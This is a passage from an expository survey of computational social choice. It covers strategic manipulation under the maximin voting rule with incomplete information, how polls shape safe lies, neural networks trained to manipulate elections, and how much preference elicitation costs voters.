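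This leaves one ballot almost blank, lacking 171 comparisons if there are 20 candidates. *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018), a shorter version of the same work, gives a direct proof in which no ballot lacks more than four comparisons. It resembles the proof for possible winners, but here the manipulator also helps c by ranking it first, so the proof adds three candidates who form a cycle. Whatever order she ranks them in, at least one gains a point, which cancels c's advantage.

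Every weak manipulation problem is a possible-winner problem in which the manipulators' ballots are blank. It is unclear whether every possible-winner problem can be turned into a weak manipulation problem, since there may be no blank ballot to give to a manipulator.

#### Checking that a lie is safe

Dominating manipulation is also related to possible winners. In the example, DACB and the sincere ballot give different results only when the sincere ballot would elect B, so whether DACB dominates the sincere ballot depends on whether B is a possible winner when the manipulator votes sincerely.

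Conitzer and colleagues use this idea to prove that, under maximin, it is NP-hard to decide whether one given ballot dominates another, even when each partial vote lacks only a constant number of comparisons. A voter considering a promising ballot may therefore have no efficient way to tell whether it is safe. They also state that deciding whether any dominating manipulation exists is NP-hard with at most four missing comparisons per ballot. Their method for several other rules didn't settle this case, so they used a separate reduction from exact cover, but the paper omits the proof.

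### An algorithm for guaranteed success

Strong manipulation by one voter remains easy because the greedy algorithm can be combined with the test for necessary winners. To make c win alone, the manipulator fills her ballot as follows:

1. Put c first.
2. For each unplaced rival w and each opponent y of c, complete the other ballots in the worst way for c, as in the necessary-winner test (y above c where possible, then w as high as possible).
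3. Add the manipulator's own vote, which gives c one more vote against y and gives w one more vote against each candidate not yet on her ballot. If w's smallest count is then below c's count against y for every choice of y, w may take the next place.
4. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no rival qualifies at some point, answer "impossible".

In the eight-voter election, suppose she wants to elect D and knows that the seventh voter ranks A first. Once she ranks D first, D has 4 votes against every other candidate. If she ranked A second, A could reach 4 against B, and if she ranked B second, B could reach 4 against C, so neither is safe there. C can reach only 3 against A, so she ranks C second. B is then safe in third place because it is below C, and A goes last, making her ballot DCBA.

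If she knows nothing about how the seventh voter orders A, B and C, any of the three could reach a score of 4 if she ranks it second. The algorithm then stops and correctly returns "impossible".

The worst completions in step 2 don't depend on the manipulator's ballot, so she needs to compute them only once. The greedy choice is safe for the same reason as in the original algorithm.

Strong manipulation by one voter is coNP-hard under Copeland's rule, even when each ballot is missing at most ten comparisons. Necessary winners are also hard to identify under this rule.

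#### When any comparison may be slightly wrong

When votes are partial, the manipulator knows some comparisons for certain and nothing about the others. A manipulator who relies on past elections may instead have a complete guess for each ballot, any part of which could be wrong. *Distance Restricted Manipulation in Voting* (Anand and Dey, 2020) measures this uncertainty by the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that separate the guess from the true ballot.

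Strong manipulation under maximin is still easy for one voter. The algorithm changes only in how it constructs the worst completion. On each ballot, it moves c just below y if the permitted number of swaps allows it, then uses any remaining swaps to raise w. Weak manipulation is NP-complete even when each ballot may be wrong by at most three swaps.

A small error in the guess can remove the guarantee. Suppose the eighth voter guesses that the seventh voted ABCD. If the guess is wrong by at most one swap, voting DCBA still guarantees that D wins. If it could be wrong by two, the true ballot might be BCAD, and DCBA would then elect C. No other ballot would be safe either, because each of the three rivals could gain a point from the seventh voter, and the eighth voter has to help at least one of them.

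### Why opportunistic manipulation is hard

Dey and colleagues use a reduction from exact cover, the problem used earlier for possible winners, to prove that opportunistic manipulation is hard for one voter. This result is new and does not follow from the hardness of coalitional manipulation.

The election has a candidate for each element, the manipulator's candidate c, and six others called d, x, y, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Each set produces one partial vote, which lacks the eight comparisons of x and the set's three elements with d and y. One more partial vote lacks the three comparisons among z₁, z₂ and z₃.

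For c to win, d must overtake each element on at least one partial vote to keep that element's score low enough. On each partial vote, the elements of the corresponding set are known to be above x, so whenever d overtakes one of them, it also overtakes x, which raises d's score. For c to still win, d can do this on only as many ballots as there are sets in an exact cover. With six elements, for example, d can overtake x on only two ballots, so the two corresponding sets must together contain all six elements.

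If there is no exact cover, c can't win in any extension, so every ballot is trivially an opportunistic manipulation and the answer is yes. If there is one, c can win, and the three z candidates play the same role as A, B and C in the eight-voter election. The manipulator could choose the right ballot for any particular ordering of them, but no single ballot is right for every ordering, so the answer is no. An efficient algorithm for opportunistic manipulation would therefore also determine whether an exact cover exists.

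In this construction, however, writing a reasonable ballot is easy. The manipulator should put c first, y above x, x above d, and d above the elements. Only the order of the z candidates is in doubt, and if any viable extensions exist, every order fails in at least one of them. The hard part is finding out whether c can win at all, but the manipulator can cast the same ballot without knowing this.

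### From weighted coalitions to one uncertain voter

An older result models uncertainty about the other votes with probabilities instead of partial ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, under weak assumptions, if manipulation by a weighted coalition with full information is hard, then manipulation by a single voter who is uncertain about the others' votes is also hard. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm, in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, cite this as one reason to study coalitions even when the main interest is in individual manipulators. Under maximin, the weighted coalition problem is hard with four candidates.

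The election used earlier for that result had three manipulators, with weights 6, 4 and 2, who wanted to elect p. Suppose the voter with weight 2 is now the only manipulator, and she thinks the other two will each choose one of the 24 rankings at random. Every pair of ballots from them has a positive probability, so she can give p some chance of winning exactly when the three could have elected p together. Deciding whether she can do this is as hard as PARTITION, the number-splitting problem.

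Weights are also unnecessary. One can replace a voter of weight 6 with six ordinary voters who are certain to vote alike, although nobody knows how. To cover a manipulator with one ordinary vote, one can turn all three original manipulators into such blocs, double the size of every group in the election, and then add her as an extra voter. Before she votes, p's score differs from its best rival's by at least two, so her ballot can't affect whether p wins. The hard problem is to decide whether p has any chance of winning.

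The correlation between voters is essential here. With only four candidates, it would be easy to decide whether p could win if the votes had equal weight and the unknown ballots were independent.

A chance above zero may also be too small to matter. In the example, if the manipulator votes pabc, p wins only if the voter with weight 4 also votes pabc and the voter with weight 6 votes pbca, which has a probability of 1 in 576. A voter who couldn't distinguish such a chance from zero would rarely vote differently because of it.

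### When the rule itself is uncertain

A university department might ask its graduate students to rank job candidates without telling them how it will combine the rankings. In *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, Elkind and Erdélyi (2012) study a voter who knows all the other ballots but knows only that the voting rule is on a given list. She wants candidate p to be the only winner under every rule on the list.

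To handle a finite list of rules such as maximin, Borda and Copeland, the greedy algorithm needs only one change, which is to place a rival next only if it would score below p under every rule. The printed proof assumes that if the algorithm gets stuck, a single rule blocks all the remaining rivals, but different rules may block different rivals. The argument for maximin alone fills this gap, because if some ballot works under every rule, the unplaced rival it ranks highest can safely go next under every rule.

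In the eight-voter election used to illustrate the greedy algorithm, the ballot BADC makes B win alone under both maximin and Borda. If the rule could also be Copeland, the voter can't guarantee that B wins alone, because B can win at most two pairwise contests and whichever of A and D she ranks higher will also win two.

A voter who knows the rule is maximin but not how officials will break ties faces the same kind of uncertainty. To be sure of electing p, she has to make p the only winner. She can use the ordinary greedy algorithm to check whether this is possible.

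Uncertainty about the rule can make a coalition's problem easier to compute. Suppose the rule is either maximin or the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares a tie among all the candidates. To win alone under both rules, p must be the Condorcet winner, which maximin also elects. The manipulators therefore only need to rank p first and check whether p beats every other candidate head to head, whereas under maximin alone their problem is NP-complete. This stricter goal makes the computation easier, but a coalition that could have elected p only through a majority cycle now has no ballots that work.

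### Does ignorance protect elections?

Under maximin, a single voter with incomplete information can efficiently find a ballot that guarantees her success whenever one exists. This is an exception to the conclusion of Dey and colleagues that computational hardness "continues to be a valid obstruction to manipulation" when voters have incomplete information.

The voter's ignorance makes such a ballot less likely to exist, while the difficulty of the calculation adds no protection here. Her ballot can't make c the sole winner in an extension where c trails a rival before she votes. If c already leads in every extension, she only needs to avoid spoiling its victory. Her vote can therefore turn an uncertain win into a certain one only if c's worst case is a tie for first place.

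The other three goals are hard to compute only in the worst case. In Dey and colleagues' hardness proofs, the numbers of candidates and partial votes grow with the size of the exact cover problem. With few candidates, one can often solve all four problems directly, since maximin depends only on the pairwise table. With three candidates and 100 other voters, the table has three independent counts, each between 0 and 100, so at most about 1.03 million tables are possible. A computer can go through the ballots one at a time, keep a list of the tables that could result, and then test each of the manipulator's six possible ballots. With four candidates, the limit rises to about a trillion, although far fewer tables are possible if most comparisons are known.

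These goals also ignore probabilities, which a real voter would probably consider. If the six orders in the first example are equally likely, DACB elects D half the time and the sincere ballot one time in six. The goals don't distinguish between these ballots, since both achieve weak manipulation for D and neither achieves opportunistic or strong manipulation. A voter facing many candidates could draw random completions of the other ballots and count how often each ballot she was considering succeeded. A sample of 1,000 would usually estimate a ballot's chance of success to within about three percentage points. This wouldn't necessarily find the best ballot, but it could find one better than the sincere ballot.

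Dey and colleagues call for research on average cases and for experiments on how people manipulate with incomplete information. Without such evidence, the hardness results show little about how often missing information would stop a voter who would accept a good chance of success.

Conitzer and colleagues proved that a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no dominating manipulation under any Condorcet-consistent rule, including maximin. This guarantee doesn't depend on computational hardness. The argument is simple when the number of other voters is even. Any insincere ballot must rank some candidate y above a candidate x whom the voter prefers. Half of the others might rank x first and y second, and the other half might do the reverse. Her ballot would then decide the Condorcet winner, and lying would elect y. The result protects an election against voters who refuse to take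 any risk, but a voter who considers such an even split very unlikely may still expect to gain by lying.

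## What a voter can gain from polls and other summaries

Before an election, voters may see a poll, but they rarely see parts of one another's ballots. A pollster who asks everyone for a full ranking could publish the winner, every candidate's maximin score, or a table of who beats whom. Each summary is consistent with a different set of profiles.

Reijngoud and Endriss (2012) set out a standard model in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*. Everyone answers the poll sincerely. One voter then considers changing her ballot, assuming the others will vote as they told the pollster. She works out from the published summary and her own ranking which ballots the others might have cast. She lies only if some false ballot is a dominating manipulation, meaning it could help her and can't hurt her. From here on, a safe lie means such a ballot. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in a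 fixed order, here alphabetical.

### One election, four polls

The nine-voter election used to illustrate the greedy algorithm shows how much the type of poll matters. The ninth voter's sincere ranking is ABCD. If she votes sincerely, C wins with 4 points, A and B have 3 each, and D has 2.

| What she learns | Her safe lie | Winner if she uses it |
|---|---|---|
| C is winning | BACD | B |
| Who beats whom | None | C (she votes sincerely) |
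| All four scores | ABDC | A |
| All the margins | ABDC | A |

If she knows only that C is winning, she can safely swap A and B. The swap may give B a point and cannot help C or D, so the winner will be either C or B. In this election, B gains a point, ties with C and wins. She can't safely help A, which is already first on her ballot. A could win only if C lost a point, which would require her to rank D above C, and D might be close enough behind C to win as a result.

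A voter who knows the scores can tell that voting ABDC can't elect D. D has 2 points and can gain at most one, while C will keep at least 3 and would win a tie with D alphabetically. The vote takes a point from C, and A wins the resulting tie.

The majority graph shows who wins each pairwise contest but not by how much. In this example, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. Every candidate loses to at least one other, so the voter can't tell from the graph who is winning. If A is narrowly ahead, voting BACD could elect B instead. If C is ahead with D close behind, voting ABDC could elect D. Each of the other 21 false ballots can also backfire.

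With the full table of margins, she can subtract her own ballot and work out the result of any other ballot she might cast.

### Which summaries prevent manipulation

Reijngoud and Endriss generalised the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to polls. Under the theorem's usual conditions, a rule remains manipulable whenever the published summary lets a voter compute the result of every ballot she could cast. For maximin, the margin table is enough to compute these results. Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, proved that when voters have such a summary, the share of profiles in which someone has a reason to lie is the same as with full information.

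Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues proved in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* that maximin is manipulable even when voters learn only the winner. Their proof uses the swap from the example, which is safe for any voter who ranks the winner third or lower. They also showed that if a rule is manipulable from a summary that reveals the winner, it is manipulable from any more detailed summary. Maximin is therefore also manipulable when the scores are published.

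That argument doesn't cover the majority graph, which doesn't always reveal the maximin winner. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that maximin is manipulable from the majority graph when the number of voters is even. Manipulation is also possible with an odd number. Suppose two of five voters rank BAC and the other three rank ABC, CAB and CBA respectively. B beats both rivals, and A beats C. If the ABC voter buries B by voting ACB, all three candidates tie on 2 points and A wins the alphabetical tie-break. She can tell from the majority graph alone that this is safe, because C cannot win. B will have at least 2 points, C can have at most 2 because it loses to A, and B wins a tie with C.

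However, Endriss and colleagues proved that a voter who knows only the majority graph has no safe lie under maximin if every candidate loses at least one contest. Any lie must move some candidate y above a candidate x whom the voter prefers. If y was losing to x, the lie may give y the point it needs to overtake the voter's favourite. If y was beating x, the lie may take a point from x and make y win instead.

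The argument holds only if there are enough voters for the margins to be uncertain. With the three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, the voter who cast BCA can deduce the other two from the majority graph. A is winning on the tie-break, but the voter can make C the Condorcet winner by voting CBA instead. The protection also applies only to elections without an unbeaten candidate, so it doesn't protect a Condorcet winner from burying.

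### Polls that voters answer again and again

A group choosing a meeting date online might let people revise their rankings as often as they like while the site displays the current winner. Endriss and colleagues asked whether voters in this situation eventually stop changing their ballots. In their model, voters start with sincere ballots and change them one at a time, in any order, using any safe lie.

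Under maximin, the winner eventually stops changing. No voter will move her least favourite candidate up from last place, because that candidate might be just behind the leader. She also can't safely move the leader below anyone it was above, since this might lower the leader's score by a point and let her least favourite win. The leader's score therefore never falls. A new leader must have either a higher score or the same score and an earlier place in the tie-breaking order, so the leader can change only a limited number of times.

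A Condorcet winner who leads at the start therefore stays in the lead. In the 100-voter election used to illustrate burying, B's 45 supporters could defeat A by voting BCA. If they know only that A is winning, that vote is too risky because it raises C, their least favourite.

The ballots themselves may never stop changing. If C is far ahead, a voter with the ranking ABC who doesn't remember her earlier attempts may keep swapping A and B, unaware that neither can catch up. Under some rules that award points by position, even the winner can keep changing. Endriss and colleagues give a three-voter example with 3, 2 and 0 points for first, second and third place.

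When voters can see every ballot, the known guarantees that repeated voting settles covered only plurality and veto. Publishing less information about the ballots therefore makes repeated voting under maximin more predictable, though Endriss and colleagues left open whether the eventual winner is a good choice.

### How often someone has a reason to lie

*Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, by Veselova and Karabekyan, calculates how often a poll gives at least one voter a safe lie. It covers 12 rules, including maximin, with three candidates, 3 to 20 voters and every profile equally likely. With full information, at least one voter has a safe lie in at most 40% of profiles under each rule. When voters learn only the winner, the share for maximin is close to 100% with more than six voters.

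The way the model counts manipulation therefore makes it seem more common when voters have less information. Anyone who ranks the winner last can safely swap her first two choices, and with 20 voters the chance that at least one of them ranks the winner last is over 99.9%. Most of these swaps don't change the result, but the voter tries one because she can't tell the few profiles where it works from the many where it doesn't. Veselova had already recommended also measuring how often a lie succeeds, but she did so for six other rules, not maximin.

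#### When others may lie too

A swap that is safe on its own can backfire if other voters are also voting insincerely. Suppose C is winning, and a voter with the ranking ABC plans to vote BAC. Voters with the ranking BAC have the same reason to vote ABC. If there are equally many ABC and BAC voters and they all swap, the changes cancel out. If she alone had voted sincerely, A would have gained a vote against B, which might have been enough to elect A, her favourite.

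Veselova and Karabekyan therefore considered voters who also check that a lie is safe if everyone else with a safe lie uses it, and even more cautious voters who check every possible group of such liars. For maximin, the share of profiles in which someone still has a reason to lie is:

| What voters learn | 19 voters, if all the others lie | 19 voters, if any group may lie | 20 voters, either case |
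|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking of candidates by score | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Which candidates are tied for first | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| The winner after tie-breaking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When voters learn only the final winner, the share is zero with 11 or more voters if they expect all the others to lie, and with nine or more if they think any group might. Smaller committees are less protected, and with six voters the share is 57% in both cases. With full information, taking the other liars into account reduces maximin's share by at most about two percentage points.

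The figures for 19 and 20 voters differ sharply, which is a reason not to extrapolate from any single one. A zero means only that every lie carries some risk, and some voters may take that risk.

### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, dropped the requirement that a lie be safe. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, in 26 sizes to test whether a network could choose one voter's ballot so that the voter gains on average.

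Each network received the voter's utility for every candidate, along with one of six kinds of information about the sincere ballots:

- the number of first places for each candidate
- the ranking of candidates by first places
- the majority matrix, which is the majority graph in table form
- the margin matrix, which contains every pairwise margin
- the qualitative margin matrix, which ranks the margins by size without giving the numbers
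- the sincere winners, including any ties.

The network then assigned a probability to every possible ranking, and the voter cast the most probable one. With six candidates, there are 720 rankings.

The elections had 3 to 6 candidates and 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters. The eight rules were plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Black's rule, maximin, Nanson's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, and Stable Voting refines Split Cycle to leave fewer ties. Each combination of rule, electorate size, number of candidates, kind of information and network size needed its own network, so one round of training on one type of electorate required 29,952 networks.

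The electorates came from three models. In the uniform model, each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on a two-dimensional map, and voters prefer candidates closer to them. In the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the more it differs from a central ranking.

#### Measuring the profit

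The profitability of a ballot is how much more expected utility it gives the voter than a sincere ballot would, divided by the difference between the voter's highest and lowest utilities. A lottery with equal chances breaks ties.

Suppose the ninth voter in the earlier example has utilities of 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. If she votes sincerely, C wins and she gets a utility of 0.3. The ballot BACD makes B and C tie, which gives her an expected utility of 0.5 and a profitability of (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25. ABDC makes A, B and C tie and has a profitability of about 0.42. Her best ballot is BADC, which elects B outright and has a profitability of 0.5.

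Holliday and colleagues averaged this figure over at least 4,096 new elections per network, and about 36,000 on average. For comparison, they calculated the profit of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always chooses the best response.

#### What the networks achieved against maximin

Across the three types of electorate, maximin and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules overall. In the spatial model, even the best networks gained nothing by manipulating maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. These rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the spatial model usually produces one, so opportunities to manipulate are probably rare. Holliday and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Voting also elects Condorcet winners but had different results.

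In the other two models, large enough networks gained by manipulating every rule, including maximin, with only the majority matrix. Knowing the size of the margins helped substantially only against Borda and Black's rule. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they were enough to gain only against plurality and perhaps Borda.

Manipulators who knew only the sincere winners made an average profit that was negative or barely positive under maximin, compared with 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff.

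In the nine-voter example, by contrast, the winner's name was more useful than the majority graph. The cautious voter tells only lies that cannot backfire, and the winner's name lets her find one. But this safe swap rarely changes the outcome, so it adds little to an average. A network given the majority matrix can use a lie that usually helps and occasionally hurts, which the cautious voter would refuse.

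Maximin and instant runoff seem to resist manipulation in different ways. In the uniform and Mallows models, networks given the majority matrix or the margins gained similarly little under both rules. An ideal manipulator could gain less under maximin than under instant runoff, so the networks achieved a larger share of the possible gain under maximin.

Computational hardness was a poor predictor of these results. The networks learned to gain from manipulating Nanson's rule in two of the three models, although this manipulation is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. They gained less under maximin, even though the greedy algorithm makes the single voter's problem easy.

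#### How much the networks reveal

A voter might have been able to gain even where a network failed to. Sincere voting always has a profitability of 0, so a network with a negative average did worse than a voter who ignored the poll. The training also rewarded networks for choosing one of the best ballots, regardless of how much that ballot gained, while the final measure depends on the size of the gain.

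Under maximin, the margin matrix contains everything a voter needs to find her best ballot, so any gap between a network given this matrix and the ideal manipulator comes from imperfect learning. A voter with the matrix and a computer could try all 720 rankings of six candidates. Adding the margins to the majority matrix brought only a small benefit because these networks could do little with them, so the result may understate the margins' value to such a voter.

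The ideal manipulator's profit is more informative about maximin itself. It rose with the number of candidates, but the networks captured a smaller share of it as the number went from three to six, so the gain was harder to learn in larger fields. The study stops at six candidates because a network that assigns a probability to every ranking soon becomes impractical as candidates are added. Holliday and colleagues plan to study larger fields with reinforcement learning, which trains a program through trial and error.

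The experiments also had only one manipulator per election, so they don't show what a coalition could do, what would happen if all the voters used such networks, or whether the resulting winners would be better or worse for the group. The electorates were small, and all the preferences were simulated.

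## How much voters must be asked to find the winner

To publish maximin scores, a pollster has to collect voters' preferences, which can be a lot of work for the voters. Ranking 20 candidates takes dozens of comparisons, many of which may not affect who wins. Elicitation means asking voters for parts of their rankings until the organiser can name the winner, or at least a good enough candidate.

### The cost of an exact answer

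Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, measured how much voters must communicate under 11 rules. The communication complexity of a rule is the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that the voters must send in the worst case, if the organiser asks the best possible questions. The organiser's own messages don't count. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, point out that voters have to answer the questions themselves, even though a machine does the computing, and that too many questions may lead them to answer carelessly or give up.

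Under any rule, each voter can report the position of every candidate, which takes about m log m bits for m candidates. With 20 candidates, this takes five bits per candidate, or 100 bits, though the most compact code takes only 62. Answering a yes-or-no question about every pair would take 190 bits, so pairwise questions take fewer bits only if the organiser can skip most of them.

Suppose the number of voters is odd and the organiser is looking for a Condorcet winner. A knockout tournament among 20 candidates takes 19 contests, and each voter gives one answer per contest. Every candidate except the survivor has lost once, so only the survivor can be the Condorcet winner. In a balanced draw, the survivor has beaten at least four opponents and has at most 15 left to face. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner and therefore wins under maximin, and each voter has answered at most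 34 questions. For m candidates, the total is always less than 2m bits per voter.

If the survivor loses one of the later contests, there is no Condorcet winner. The organiser then needs to know how heavily each candidate loses, and any of the remaining pairs could contain a candidate's worst defeat. The organiser can always collect full rankings instead, so the voters never need to send more than about nm log m bits in total.

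#### Why some questions are unavoidable

Lower bounds come from fooling sets. A fooling set is a collection of profiles that all have the same winner, chosen so that mixing the ballots of any two of them can produce a different winner. Here is a small example for maximin:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | b a c | c a b | a b c | a |
| Second | c a b | b a c | a b c | a |
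| Mixed | b a c | b a c | a b c | b |

The mixed profile takes voter 1 from the first profile and voter 2 from the second. Suppose the voters would send the same bits in the first two profiles. Each voter knows only her own ballot, so they would send those bits in the mixed profile too, and the organiser would wrongly announce a. With a reliable method, the voters must therefore send different bits in the first two profiles.

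The same idea works for any odd number n of voters. One voter ranks a first, and the others form pairs with opposite ballots, so a beats every rival by one vote. In each pair, the first voter may place any set of rivals above a. For any two of these profiles, some mixture of their ballots puts a rival b above a on both ballots of a pair. Then b beats a and scores at least as many points as a, so a loses if ties are broken against it.

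Each of the (n − 1)/2 pairs of voters has 2^(m−1) possible sets, so the voters must send at least (n − 1)(m − 1)/2 bits in total. With 101 voters and 20 candidates, this is 950 bits, or between nine and ten per voter.

Maximin therefore needs at least on the order of nm bits and at most on the order of nm log m. The table compares it with other rules. The last column ignores constant factors, so it shows only how the formulas differ.

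| Rule | Total bits in the worst case | Bits per voter with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | 6 |
| Instant runoff | n (log m)² | 36 |
| Bucklin | nm | 64 |
| Maximin | between nm and nm log m | 64 to 384 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | 384 |

Conitzer and Sandholm's upper and lower bounds matched for every rule they studied except maximin and instant runoff. Their method for instant runoff asks each voter for her favourite candidate and asks her again only if that candidate is eliminated. In 2026, De Panafieu and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. Their proof applies to instant runoff and doesn't narrow the gap between the bounds for maximin.

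Collecting preferences can take far fewer questions when they have more structure. If they are single-peaked on a known line and the number of voters is odd, maximin elects the median voter's favourite, so the organiser needs only each voter's first choice. With 20 candidates, five comparisons per voter are enough to find it. The organiser asks the voter to compare two neighbours near the middle of the line, and her answer shows which side her favourite is on. Repeating this with the remaining candidates roughly halves their number each time.

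### When the organiser can stop

An organiser who collects answers one at a time has to recognise when the winner is certain. This is the necessary-winner problem, which is easy to solve under maximin.

Checking whether a candidate is already certain to win is especially simple if the organiser collects whole ballots. In the worst case for candidate c, all the remaining voters rank some rival first and c last. Each of those ballots adds a point to the rival's score and nothing to c's. So c is certain to win alone exactly when its score exceeds every rival's by more than the number of missing ballots.

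This condition may not be met until most of the ballots are in, even in a landslide. Suppose there are 100 voters, and throughout the count c's score is 70% of the ballots received while its strongest rival's is 30%. The organiser can't stop until 72 ballots are in. If the split is 55% to 45%, the organiser needs 91.

Asking voters to compare two candidates at a time can identify the winner with less information than complete ballots. With ten candidates, showing that 51 voters prefer c to each of the nine rivals is enough, and this takes 459 comparisons, whereas the 72 complete ballots contain 3,240. The organiser doesn't know in advance which 51 voters to ask, but could start by asking everyone for a favourite, because a voter who names c answers all nine comparisons at once.

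Toby Walsh showed in 2008 that collecting single comparisons can also make it harder to recognise when to stop. One of his examples is the cup rule, a knockout tournament with a fixed draw, in elections with weighted votes and at least four candidates. Deciding whether the winner is certain is easy if the organiser collects whole ballots, but coNP-complete with single comparisons. The difference arises because voters whose whole ballots are missing can all vote alike, while half-finished ballots restrict different voters in different ways.

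Under maximin, however, the stopping problem is easy for both kinds of question, as Conitzer and Sandholm had already shown in 2002. It stays easy when ballots are weighted, because the necessary-winner test completes each ballot separately and works the same way whether a ballot counts once or ten times.

Choosing whom to ask is harder. The same 2002 work considered an organiser who knows how everyone will vote and wants to prove the result with as few ballots as possible. Under maximin, deciding whether k more ballots are enough to prove it is NP-complete. Real organisers don't know the votes in advance and have to rely on rules of thumb. An organiser who wants a particular candidate to win might also choose the questions dishonestly.

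### Choosing a winner from incomplete answers

For a low-stakes decision, such as where a group will eat, a nearly best option may be good enough. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, asked how much communication this saves. Under Borda, voters can divide their rankings into blocks and report only which block each candidate is in. Forty blocks are enough to guarantee a winner with at least 90% of the highest Borda score, however many candidates there are. With n voters and m candidates, the communication needed then grows like nm instead of nm log m. Under Bucklin, accepting a score within any fixed factor of the best reduces communication by at most a constant factor.

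An organiser may also have to choose a winner from the answers received so far, when there may be many possible winners and no necessary winner. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) proposes choosing the candidate whose worst possible error is smallest.

A candidate's regret is the highest score on the complete ballots minus that candidate's own score. When ballots are partial, a candidate's maximum regret is the largest regret they could have across all the ways of completing the ballots. The minimax regret is the smallest of the candidates' maximum regrets, and a candidate who achieves it is the recommended choice. If the minimax regret is 0, that candidate is certain of at least a tie for first place.

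#### Computing regret under maximin

A partial profile can have too many extensions to list. To find the maximum regret of candidate x, Lu and Boutilier therefore consider each rival w and each opponent y of x, and compute

the largest possible value of score(w) − N(x,y).

The maximum regret is the largest of these values, or 0 if they are all negative. This works because x's score is its smallest count, and subtracting the smallest count gives the largest difference.

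For each choice of w and y, the calculation completes every ballot in the worst way for x, as in the necessary-winner test. That test checks only whether w can catch up with x, but here the size of the gap matters too. The whole calculation takes on the order of nm⁴ steps. With ten candidates, there are 810 combinations of x, w and y, and each requires one pass through the ballots.

The eight-voter election used to illustrate the greedy algorithm provides an example. A ninth voter has not yet answered any questions:

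| Candidate | Score from eight ballots | Gains a point if the ninth voter ranks it above | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | C | 2 |
| B | 3 | A | 1 |
| C | 3 | D | 1 |
| D | 2 | B | 2 |

B's worst case has C as the rival and A as the opponent. If the ninth voter ranks A above B and C above D, B stays at 3 and C rises to 4, so B's maximum regret is 1. A and D could each end up two points behind B or C. The organiser should choose B or C, because either will be at most one point below the best score.

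#### A recommended candidate who cannot win

Lu and Boutilier show that the candidate with the smallest maximum regret need not be a possible winner. Their example uses a rule that gives a point to each voter's top two candidates, but the same can happen under maximin. Suppose six of 11 voters rank both A and C above B, the other five rank B above both, and the organiser doesn't know how any voter compares A with C. B then has the smallest maximum regret but cannot win, because either A or C must score six and B scores only five.

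B's score is always 5. A and C both beat B by 6 to 5, and one of them must beat the other, so that candidate is the Condorcet winner with a score of 6. B's maximum regret is therefore 1. If everyone prefers C to A, A's score is 0 and its regret is 6, and the same is true of C if everyone prefers A to C. Minimax regret selects B, although B is the Condorcet loser in every extension.

Lu and Boutilier don't regard such cases as a problem, since a possible winner may turn out to be a very poor choice. An organiser who insists on a possible winner can pick the one with the smallest maximum regret. If there is time, it would be better in this example to keep asking voters, because the winner is certain once six of them have given the same answer about A and C.

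### Choosing the next question

Minimax regret can also guide the questions. At each stage, Lu and Boutilier identify the recommended candidate x and the rival w who could beat it by the most. They then look for a question to a single voter that could reduce w's advantage. Under Borda, this works as follows:

- If the voter's preference between x and w is unknown, ask her to compare them.
- If she is known to prefer x, ask a question that might place other candidates between x and w, since this would widen x's lead on her ballot.
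- If she is known to prefer w, ask a question that might show that fewer candidates lie between the two.

The organiser estimates how much each question would help if the answer favoured candidate x, asks the one that would help most, and then recalculates every candidate's regret. No question asks for information already known, and the process ends with a candidate whose maximum regret is 0. An organiser with limited time can stop earlier and know how large the error could be.

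This choice of question doesn't carry over directly to maximin. In the example with the ninth voter, suppose the organiser has chosen B, whose most dangerous rival is C. Asking the voter to compare B with C achieves nothing, because whichever she prefers, either candidate could still finish a point behind the other.

The voter should be asked to compare A and B, because A is B's worst opponent. If she prefers B, B's score rises to 4, which no other candidate can exceed. If she prefers A, B stays at 3, A and D can reach at most 3, and C at least ties for first. One of the six possible comparisons is enough to find a co-winner. A strategy for choosing questions under maximin would have to target the contests that determine each candidate's score, which may not involve both x and w. Lu and Boutilier give strategies for Borda and similar rules, and for a rule that scores candidates by their lowest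 position on any ballot, but not for maximin.

#### Savings under Borda

They tested the strategy under Borda on two sets of real rankings. One has 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other has 3,662 ballots from Dublin North in Ireland's 2002 election, all of which rank all 12 candidates. The table gives the average number of questions per voter before the Borda winner was certain:

| Data and type of question | Guided by regret | Most new information | Random |
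|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, comparisons | 11.82 | 20.64 | 20.63 |
| Sushi, next favourite | 3.40 | 4.18 | 5.50 |
| Dublin, comparisons | 18.57 | 31.82 | 31.22 |
| Dublin, next favourite | 5.47 | 6.91 | 8.38 |

Choosing the question that reveals the most new comparisons ("most new information"), whether or not they matter to the result, was no better than asking for random comparisons. Sorting each voter's full ranking would take 25 comparisons in the sushi data and 33 in the Dublin data, so asking about the right candidates avoided roughly half of them.

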